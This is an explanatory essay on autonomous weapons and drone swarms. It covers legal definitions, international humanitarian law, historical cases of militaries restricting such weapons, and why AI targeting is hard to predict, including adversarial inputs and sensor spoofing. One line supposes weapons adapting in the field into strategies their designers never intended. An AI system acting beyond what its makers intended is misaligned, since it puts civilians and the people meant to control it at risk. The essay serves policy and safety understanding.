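# Human Control and Predictability of Autonomous Weapons and Drone Swarms

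## What counts as an autonomous weapon or a swarm?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 1980, navies have had ship defence guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and drones that search for radars and attack them unaided date from the early 1990s. Small armed drones have since become cheap enough to launch in large numbers, and software can now recognise vehicles in video and let many drones coordinate as a swarm. Armed forces want the speed and mass this offers, but they also worry, as lawyers and diplomats do, about weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee or stop.

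Much of the debate stalls over terminology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complains that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably for any weapon without constant human control, and that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win the contract. But the terms have fairly exact meanings, which are easiest to see from the steps of a single attack.

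### The steps of an attack

An armed drone circling over a road first has to find an object, which means its camera, radar or radio receiver registers the object against the background. Software then identifies the object by comparing its shape or signal with stored patterns and labeling it, for example, a tank and not a tractor. Selecting means choosing this object, out of everything in view, as the one to attack. Engaging is the attack itself, when the drone dives and detonates or releases a munition. Military writers call this sequence the kill chain. When a machine selects a target, it means only that a sensor reading has met criteria that people wrote into the software or trained it to apply, not that the machine has deliberated.

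A person can be involved at several points in this chain. In the most restrictive arrangement, the drone finds and identifies the tank, shows it to an operator, and waits for the operator to approve the attack. Academics call this having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the system carries out every step by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, because the first system won't attack and the second will attack unchecked.

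The person may also only set limits in advance on where the weapon may fly, for how long and what kinds of object it may strike, and then launch it. Those limits can be very tight (ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, warships only) or very loose, so knowing that no human is in the loop is not enough to judge how dangerous a weapon is.

### The American definition and the Geneva one

The most widely quoted definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued this policy in 2012. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This category includes supervised autonomous weapons, which let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended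 to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on whether it selects the target itself. A weapon can find, track and identify objects, rank the chosen targets, time its shot and steer itself to the target, and still be semi-autonomous as long as a person chose what it attacks. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), Gregory Allen pointed out two consequences that often surprise people. Using AI to improve a hypersonic missile's flight path does not make the missile more autonomous in this sense. The definition also does not mention machine learning, because ordinary software is enough to build an autonomous weapon. The wording may change, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tasks the Pentagon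 with rewriting the policy, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The other definition comes from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, where the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and work by consensus. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) characterizes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the text also covers systems that only damage objects or injure people.

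The verb "identify" was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and the worry was that a longer list of functions would cover fewer weapons. If a person tells a drone what a tank looks like, a government could argue that the person has done the identifying and that the drone falls outside the text. The chair put the verb back in December 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recounts that he addressed the worry by adding a clause under which a weapon is not excluded from the characterization merely because an operator set the parameters of its targets.

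The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, he put on record how the group understood the characterization, which he called a working one. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the characterization applies to a system based on what it "is capable of", regardless of what its makers intended. A formation selected by the people planning the attack counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack does not.

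A drone that looks for tanks shows how the two definitions compare. The Geneva column below applies the chair's reading.

| What the drone can do, and how people use it | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva characterization |
|---|---|---|
| It can only steer itself into the one tank that an operator has marked on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| It can only attack tanks of one formation that officers have picked out | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
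| It attacks any tank it detects inside a marked area | Autonomous | Inside |
| It could attack any tank in the area, but standing orders make an operator approve each one | Semi-autonomous, if the Pentagon intends no other use | Inside |

The two definitions agree that a drone told to attack any tank in a marked area is autonomous. The commander chose the area and the type of target, but nobody picked out the particular tanks. Without that choice, the tanks are not a "specific target group" as the U.S. Department of Defense uses the term, because its glossary excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank.

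The American and Geneva definitions differ on how to classify a drone with abilities that its owner chooses not to use. The American company Anduril says its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. The American category depends partly on intended use, which an order or a software setting can change quickly. The Geneva test depends on capability, so it would cover the Altius whether or not an operator approves each target. This makes the test harder to evade, but it also covers weapons that people currently control quite closely.

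Neither definition works well for targets that move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected those tanks in any useful sense, even though the order has not changed. Similar doubts came up in Geneva, according to a United Nations transcript. One delegation, agreeing with the Red Cross, asked to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", which would make "specific" apply to each tank rather than to the formation.

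### Where familiar weapons fall

People decide where to lay a naval mine and when to arm it, but it attacks with no person present. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, and an influence mine explodes when its sensors register the magnetic field, noise or pressure of a passing ship. Whether a mine "selects" anything is arguable. A contact mine cannot tell a destroyer from a ferry, but an influence mine set to respond only to certain ships comes close to identifying them. The Pentagon avoids the question by excluding mines from Directive 3000.09, and the GGE on LAWS left room in its 2025 draft to exclude certain types of system later.

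Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles, is a clearer case. During an engagement, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*). The crew switches it on and can stop it from firing, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. It has attracted little controversy, probably because it fires close to the ship, where there are few civilians, at objects too fast for a human gunner. The Pentagon exempts this kind of local defence from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

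The Israeli Harpy is much less constrained. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. According to CSIS, the Harpy in its autonomous mode can circle for up to nine hours while it searches for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it flies to the source and attacks. Its maker calls it an autonomous weapon. The people who launch a Harpy know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one or when.

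A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous as long as it keeps tracking the object its operator marked. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight, usually after a person has chosen the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target when the data link failed, though operators otherwise flew the weapon by hand until the final dive. If a drone loses its target behind a building and locks on to a similar object nearby, the software has in practice selected a new target, and nobody may notice.

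Some homing missiles come even closer to being autonomous, because they switch on their seekers only after launch and lock on to whatever matches their target profile. The U.S. Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how carefully the crew uses the missile, since the hardware is the same whether they fire at a lone warship or into a crowded strait.

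### What makes a swarm

A swarm is a large group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another. They exchange information during the mission, directly or through a shared network, and each adjusts to what the others are doing. If one drone crashes, another may take over its search area or its target.

A large salvo of drones has the numbers of a swarm but lacks the coordination. A hundred drones launched together, each on a programmed route to its own coordinates, may overwhelm an air defence, but if ten are lost, the other ninety don't change course. In a typical drone light show, a designer computes every path in advance, and each drone follows its own by satellite navigation. Hundreds of drones moving in formation can look as if they are responding to each other, but if one fails, the others don't move to fill the gap.

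Swarming and autonomy in attack are separate properties. A swarm can be unarmed, or can divide flying and searching among its drones while a person approves every strike. A single Harpy is autonomous in attack without being part of a swarm. The two properties tend to occur together because an operator who must approve every target for a whole swarm soon becomes the slowest part of the system. Anduril, for example, advertises teams of drones under the command of a single operator.

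### The law of attack and the need to predict

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all these weapons, and it places its duties on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. Three of its rules govern every attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
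- **Precautions in attack:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The duty to verify targets is difficult to apply to a weapon that works from a class of targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* interprets the duty as applying to the particular person or object under attack. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object detected by the sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

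To judge proportionality, someone has to estimate the harm before the attack begins, which requires a fair idea of what the weapon will do. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. It is easy to confuse with reliability, which is how often a system performs its intended function without failure under stated conditions. Understandability is how well the people responsible for a system can grasp how it works and why it acted as it did. Directive 3000.09 contains requirements of all three kinds (weapons that "function as anticipated", tests of reliability, technology that staff can explain) but defines none of the three terms.

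A weapon can be understandable, reliable or predictable without being the other two. Any sailor can understand an old contact mine, but nobody can say which ship will strike it, and after years in salt water it may not go off. An image-recognition system might hit the right vehicle in 98 of 100 trials on a desert range, which makes it reliable under those conditions. But its engineers may be unable to explain which features of the picture it responds to, and a commander about to use it in a town full of buses and burnt-out tanks has little basis for predicting what it will do. A captured rocket that fails to explode one time in three is unreliable, and its crew might have no idea how it works, but it is predictable to them if they know from long use how often it fails and that it lands where they point it.

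The difference between predictability and reliability matters because a weapon can do harm without malfunctioning. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Suppose the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital two hours after a Harpy takes off. If the Harpy detects a signal in its library, flies to the source and explodes, it has worked as designed and would pass a reliability test, even if the explosion damages the hospital.

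## Why do armed forces want weapons they can predict?

Commanders plan around weapon effects they can predict. When a battalion has to cross a river at dawn, the artillery must stop firing on the far bank before the first boats land, and the vehicles that follow need a clear road. A munition that searches the far bank for vehicles for half an hour disrupts this plan even if it works perfectly. The battalion has to keep its own vehicles out of reach until the munition has struck something or run out of fuel, and nobody can tell the drivers in advance where a wreck could block the road.

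Knowing what a weapon will do can also widen the choice of targets. Between 1991 and 2003, coalition aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over Iraq, which had placed air defences beside mosques and schools. Watts (2007) recounts in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* that the aircraft sometimes dropped laser-guided bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. These bombs did very little damage beyond what they hit, so commanders could approve attacks that they would have had to refuse with an ordinary warhead.

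Officers also fear killing their own troops. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. People made this mistake, and Ramos accepts that software might have flagged contradictions in the reports. He still argues that a person should make the final decision in close ground combat, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

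In taking responsibility, Ramos followed a professional norm that is stricter than criminal law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, and a commander who launched one in good faith would probably not be convicted for a strike that nobody could have foreseen. But the commander must still take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm beforehand, and answers to superiors for whatever the unit does. An officer who can't predict what a weapon will hit therefore has to answer for the behaviour of software that someone else wrote.

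Governments want to be able to hold fire until the last moment. According to Watts, the rules during the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan required the US defense secretary to approve most targets that turned up unexpectedly, which sometimes delayed strikes considerably. A laser-guided bomb lets governments decide late because it usually falls for less than 30 seconds, and an operator can switch off the laser during the fall to call off the hit.

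### Four weapons that armed forces restricted or gave up

Officers who say they want predictable weapons might still use whatever weapons they have. Four cases show what armed forces did when they doubted a particular weapon, and the clearest is Britain's Brimstone missile.

Brimstone dates from the Cold War, when the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a missile that crews could fire towards a column of Soviet armour and leave to find the tanks with its own radar. It entered service only in 2005, according to CSIS, when British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Crews could not use it there, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, because a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to the missile's radar, and the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact. In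 2007 the RAF urgently requested a version with a laser seeker, which let the crew mark the target and keep control. It entered service the following year. Later, over Syria and Iraq, the rules still kept crews from using the autonomous mode, according to UST Media.

FlightGlobal gives a more mundane explanation, that the designers had planned for massed armour and the RAF ended up in a different kind of war. This still fits the predictability argument quite well, because almost anything that resembled an armoured vehicle in the target area on a Cold War front would have been hostile. In Afghanistan, the same radar and software gave much less assurance that a target was hostile. Britain restricted the autonomous mode but didn't remove it, and a datasheet from the manufacturer, MBDA (2023), still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once.

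The SWORDS robots that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007 were small tracked vehicles with a machine gun. They were not autonomous, because an operator steered and fired them by remote control, but the gun turret sometimes moved without a command. *Armed Robots Sidelined in Iraqi Fight* reports that the gun never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it", as the Army official Kevin Fahey told a robotics conference. Fahey blamed a rushed development that had skipped thorough engineering, and warned that one really bad accident might keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

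Press reports then claimed that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq. The manufacturer and the Army's programme manager denied this, and *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrected the story. The manufacturer called it "an urban legend", according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq*. Funding may also have played a part, since Strange Horizons reported that the programme had lost it. The Army had only three of the robots in Iraq, so it gave up little by leaving them idle. Still, Fahey's account is direct evidence that a few unexplained movements can make users lose trust in a weapon, even if it never fires by itself.

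The evidence is weaker for LOCAAS, the US Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition meant to search up to 50 square kilometres for missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and tanks. It would scan the ground with a laser, compare the shapes it detected with a stored catalogue, and attack a match. After a successful armed test, the Air Force added a data link so that a person could take part in the decision. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that the Air Force did this because it doubted the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting. The munition was then the service's top priority in armament development, but Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop.

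The Air Force ended the programme anyway. Watts thought the main obstacle was senior leaders' cultural reluctance to accept a truly autonomous weapon, since the recognition software had done surprisingly well in tests. But he inferred this largely from the data link and from the Army's decision to drop a similar loitering missile, where cost was also a concern. The expected price of a LOCAAS had risen from $33,000 to about $75,000, still far below the roughly $2 million price of a Tomahawk cruise missile, so price alone is not a convincing explanation. But many military research projects end after a demonstration, whether or not they are autonomous, so distrust only partly explains the cancellation, though it explains the data link well.

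The US Navy's reasons for giving up the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which it had deployed from 1982, are even less clear. This missile flew to the area where an enemy ship was expected and searched for it with a radar seeker. It had a range of several hundred miles but flew at only three-quarters of the speed of sound, so a flight of 250 nautical miles took about half an hour. In that time, a ship travelling at 30 knots could move 15 miles in any direction, and the ship nearest the missile might by then be a neutral freighter.

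The anti-ship Tomahawk was short-lived because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships at such distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, mentions a related argument, that the seeker was ill-suited to waters where hostile and neutral ships mixed. He finds it unconvincing because any war with the Soviet Union would have required the Navy to fight in the crowded Mediterranean and Baltic. He puts more weight on a doctrine that relied on carrier aircraft to sink ships. The timing also suggests a simpler motive. The Navy converted its roughly 600 anti-ship Tomahawks to attack targets on land after the Cold War, when the Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat and land-attack missiles were in demand. The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* describes the later American LRASM's route-planning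 capability as highly autonomous, so the United States evidently had no lasting objection to autonomy in such missiles.

### What officers tell researchers

Surveys can reveal motives that procurement decisions leave unclear. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has run the best-known ones, using conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge hypothetical technologies whose features vary at random. Their answers show how much each feature matters to them, which is useful because officers may not know or want to say why they distrust a machine. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes one experiment that varied nine attributes, including how the military uses the technology, for what outcome and with what oversight.

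*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it, so better engineering or tighter rules could presumably reduce their distrust.

Distrust might not stop officers from using a weapon. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. A commander who distrusts a drone may still launch it if the alternative is to send a patrol. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, uses an October 2023 conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study AI that helps senior leaders make strategic decisions, so it provides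 little evidence about whether a captain would trust an armed drone.

More recent research also treats too much distrust as a danger. Samotin (2026) describes an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a demographically similar group. It tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and for the opposite error, algorithm aversion. The paper, as quoted in Defense One (2026), describes aversion as an inclination to "prematurely distrust automated outputs" in ways that make accidents more likely. The cadets were judging decision aids, not weapons, and probably few of them had commanded troops in combat. But aversion matters for weapons too, since an officer who switches off a sound defensive system may lose the ship.

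### Chinese officers have similar doubts

Chinese defence experts have also expressed misgivings about AI they cannot trust, although Americans sometimes assume that China would field such weapons with fewer qualms. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by People's Liberation Army officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of them worried that insufficiently trustworthy AI might attack friendly forces, kill civilians or help to start or widen a war, and that it would fight less well. Several thought that their military's standards and testing were too weak to produce AI that it could trust.

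American officers share these worries, and the Chinese writers had no obvious reason to flatter a foreign audience. But engineers who describe a problem at length may also be asking for money to solve it, and journal articles do not show what commanders would order in a war. The same writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. China has meanwhile kept developing swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Bresnick also writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the army's centralized decision-making may keep it from making full use of AI that supports decisions. That would slow adoption even if officers trusted the machines completely.

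### Weapons that nobody could steer

Armed forces have used weapons they could barely control. On 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, the British army released chlorine gas from cylinders in its trenches and relied on the wind to carry it to the Germans. In places the wind was too weak or blew the wrong way, and the gas poisoned British soldiers. The army kept using gas but came to rely more on shells and projectors, which depended less on the wind.

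Navies have laid enormous numbers of sea mines without knowing which ships would strike them. But a navy knows where its own minefields are and can route its ships around them. It loses this assurance if the mines drift, and in 1907 a Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them.

Modern forces accept some loss of control as well. Homing missiles generally cannot be recalled once fired (Lipton, 2023). *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have supervised autonomous modes. The US military has had weapons with some autonomous functions for eight decades (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021). The US military used an air-dropped weapon that releases submunitions over a group of vehicles, each of which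 then picks its own target. A missile that would have delivered a similar submunition much farther never entered service.

The American research organisation CNA (2018) goes further and argues that the problems people usually fear from autonomy pose little real risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire, because armed forces use a weapon as part of a larger process with other safeguards. This is a fair objection to arguments that treat the weapon in isolation. But in the Brimstone case, that process led the RAF to keep the missile's autonomous mode switched off.

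### Predictability or jobs?

Insisting on human judgment may also protect the people whose jobs depend on it. Laser-guided bombs had proved effective over Vietnam by 1972, but the US Air Force did not wholeheartedly adopt them until 1991. Watts blames the delay partly on fighter pilots who prized their skill at dive-bombing, though he grants that the bombs needed clear air. A wish for predictability cannot explain the delay, because a guided bomb is more predictable than an unguided one. Bomber crews likewise resisted long-range cruise missiles until President Carter cancelled their new bomber, the B-1, in 1977. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* says that a pilot-centric culture later made the Air Force a "stubborn laggard" in adopting remotely piloted drones. The argument continues. The Air Force paused its next crewed fighter in July 2024, partly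 because of advances in autonomous aircraft, and reinstated it in March 2025, according to Brown.

On balance, distrust of unpredictable weapons best explains the limits that armed forces put on weapons they already have. Self-interest does not explain the Brimstone decision, because the same Tornado crews flew with the missile before and after it gained a laser seeker, and the data link on LOCAAS did not save any pilot's job. The interests of pilots and other established branches better explain why armed forces are slow to buy machines that would replace them. For example, the aviators who dominated the US Navy had little enthusiasm for the Tomahawk, a ship-launched rival to their aircraft.

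How much unpredictability armed forces will accept depends largely on what else is available. American fighter crews kept the Sparrow air-to-air missile despite its dismal record over Vietnam because they needed a guided missile to stop nuclear bombers at night or in bad weather. Shillelagh, a guided missile for US Army tanks, hit 80 percent of the time in trials at under 2,000 metres, but in the field its fire-control system often failed to stay ready to fire. The Army had a perfectly good tank gun and went back to it. Britain could do without Brimstone's autonomous mode while it was fighting insurgents who could seldom threaten its aircraft and crews had time to hold a laser on the target. A warship's crew facing several missiles seconds from impact has no comparable substitute for automatic fire.

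## What makes autonomous weapons hard to predict?

How well a crew can predict what a weapon will do depends partly on the weapon and partly on where they use it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability, which is close to reliability, is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions. A drone that maps tunnels by itself may be technically very predictable, because it avoids the walls and returns with a good map every time. But its operators can't predict which way it will turn at each junction, because they don't know the layout of the tunnels.

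Better engineering makes a weapon more technically predictable, but some operational unpredictability is inherent in its use. A crew launches a Harpy, for example, because they don't know where the enemy's radars are. According to CCW GGE (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, some unpredictability is therefore to be expected in every autonomous weapon, though limits on its task, area and flight time can reduce it. Predictability also depends on the users' knowledge and the surroundings (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), so a manufacturer cannot certify it once for all uses.

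### Conditions unlike the training data

Software that recognises vehicles usually learns from labelled pictures. During training, a program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the software's answers match the labels. The software can come to rely on any feature that separates the labelled groups, even one that has little to do with the type of vehicle. For example, if engineers film tanks with a heat camera only while the engines are running, the software may learn to identify a tank by the hot patch at its rear. It could then miss a tank that has been parked overnight, or mistake a delivery lorry that has just stopped for a tank.

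Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* gives the example of a weapon trained on Russian uniforms, which would be less reliable against Chinese ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes errors that might never appear in testing, such as software mistaking a radiator for a person.

More data would help, but an army can't easily film its enemy's newest vehicles under fire and in smoke. UNIDIR expects this difficulty to cause a gap between performance in tests and in the field. War also changes what things look like. In 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine began welding sheet-metal shells over their tanks to protect them from drones, and some of these tanks looked more like garden sheds. Software trained on pre-war photographs could easily miss them, and if engineers retrained it on the new shape, it might mistake sheds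 for tanks and attack them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this kind of decline in performance over time among the risks that separate modern AI weapons from older automatic ones.

### Models whose reasoning nobody can read

In a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the rule that led to an attack, for example that the signal matched entry 14 in the radar library. In a neural network, the usual kind of learned model, the rule is spread across millions of numbers, so an engineer can't find it in any one place. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a small change in the input can change the output drastically, that there is typically no theory to guarantee the model's behavior, and that its opacity makes failures hard to diagnose. After a mistaken strike, engineers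 may know that the network labelled a bus as a rocket launcher but not which other buses it would mislabel.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment with neural networks that generally identified objects about as well as people do. Researchers showed them images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and the networks identified these as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Researchers still find inputs that fool newer networks. Scharre worried less about the number of such mistakes than about how different they were from human ones. An operator can guard against errors that a person might make, like confusing two similar trucks in bad light, but would be unlikely to think of guarding against these.

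The danger also depends on what the network is connected to. If it only labels images for an analyst, the analyst can ignore an absurd label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that the same software could cause unforeseeable mistaken attacks if it is built into a weapon that engages targets by itself.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that weapons might adapt in the field and develop strategies their designers never intended. This is mainly a risk with systems that keep learning after their release, which recognition software on a drone normally doesn't do. That software always gives the same output for the same image, but no two images from a battlefield are exactly the same.

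### More situations than anyone can test

If a weapon's behaviour depended on just 20 conditions, each with only two states (rain or no rain, smoke or no smoke), testers would face more than a million combinations. The real number is far larger. Scharre cites the US Air Force's chief scientist, whose office concluded in 2015 that autonomy software has too many possible states to test each one. Even in ordinary software, rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code, which would still leave 2,000 to 10,000 in a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's.

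Testers can also miss how a well-known condition will affect a system. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, crossing the international date line shut down all their onboard computer systems, a problem no test had revealed, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

Testers therefore have to work with samples, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

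(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

If a weapon completes 100 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 percent. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take about three years at 40 trials every working day. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Few armed forces could afford this with live munitions, and the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office in 2025.

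Whether one failure in 10,000 is a strict standard depends on how often a weapon has the opportunity to fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent. But the coalition had 60 batteries and flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if a battery wrongly fires only once in a million observations, a few million observations will produce a few wrong shots.

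The formula also assumes that the trials are representative of combat. Suppose that one vehicle in every 100 in a combat zone is on fire, that the weapon always misidentifies burning vehicles, and that the test range has none. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the testers report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. In combat, the weapon fails once in 100 attacks, at least 100 times the reported rate. Computer simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but it includes only the conditions its designers thought of. Good testers also deliberately look for difficult cases. This finds more faults than random trials do, but the formula then no longer gives the failure rate in combat.

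Holland Michel, in a later report for UNIDIR, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is a little too strong, since engineers foresee many of them. Spazian and colleagues conclude from Holland Michel's description that it may be impossible to hold anyone legally responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated, even though everyone involved knows that some failures will happen.

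### Enemies who deceive the sensors

Autonomous weapons are hard to predict partly because enemies deliberately try to fool their sensors. In one American test, Marines walked around for six days while engineers trained a system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. Any sentry would have noticed the Marines giggling under the box, but engineers had trained the software on people walking.

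An enemy can also send false data (spoofing) or break into the software. Scharre adds a third method, behavioural hacking, in which the enemy studies how the weapon reacts and then provokes the reaction it wants. If a drone always attacks a certain radar signal, anyone with a suitable transmitter can lure it away from the real radar, or towards a hospital. A weapon that its owner can easily predict may therefore also be easy for an enemy to exploit. Decoys have long fooled human pilots and gunners too, but a trick that works on one copy of the software will probably work on the others.

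Testing cannot establish in advance how often an autonomous weapon will fail, because the enemy devises new tactics after seeing it used. The failure rate may then rise suddenly, even though the weapon has not changed.

### Faults where software meets hardware

Some of the best recent evidence that autonomous weapons are hard to predict comes from accidents unrelated to choosing targets. In July 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous drone boats off California. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was thrown into the water and rescued.

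A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Each part may pass its own tests and still fail when connected to the other. For example, one program may stop sending commands in order to stop the boat, while the engine controller is designed to keep the engine running when no commands arrive. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which had supplied some of the autonomy software. Nobody has published how many test runs went well, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often such boats fail.

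A similar problem occurred in the air in April 2026, when the YFQ-42, a prototype drone fighter built by General Atomics to fly alongside crewed jets, crashed. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the company's president traced the crash to a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, a fault in flying rather than targeting. In June, the Air Force gave General Atomics and its competitor Anduril contracts to build the first of these aircraft. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software, so engineers will again have to make one company's software work with another's machine.

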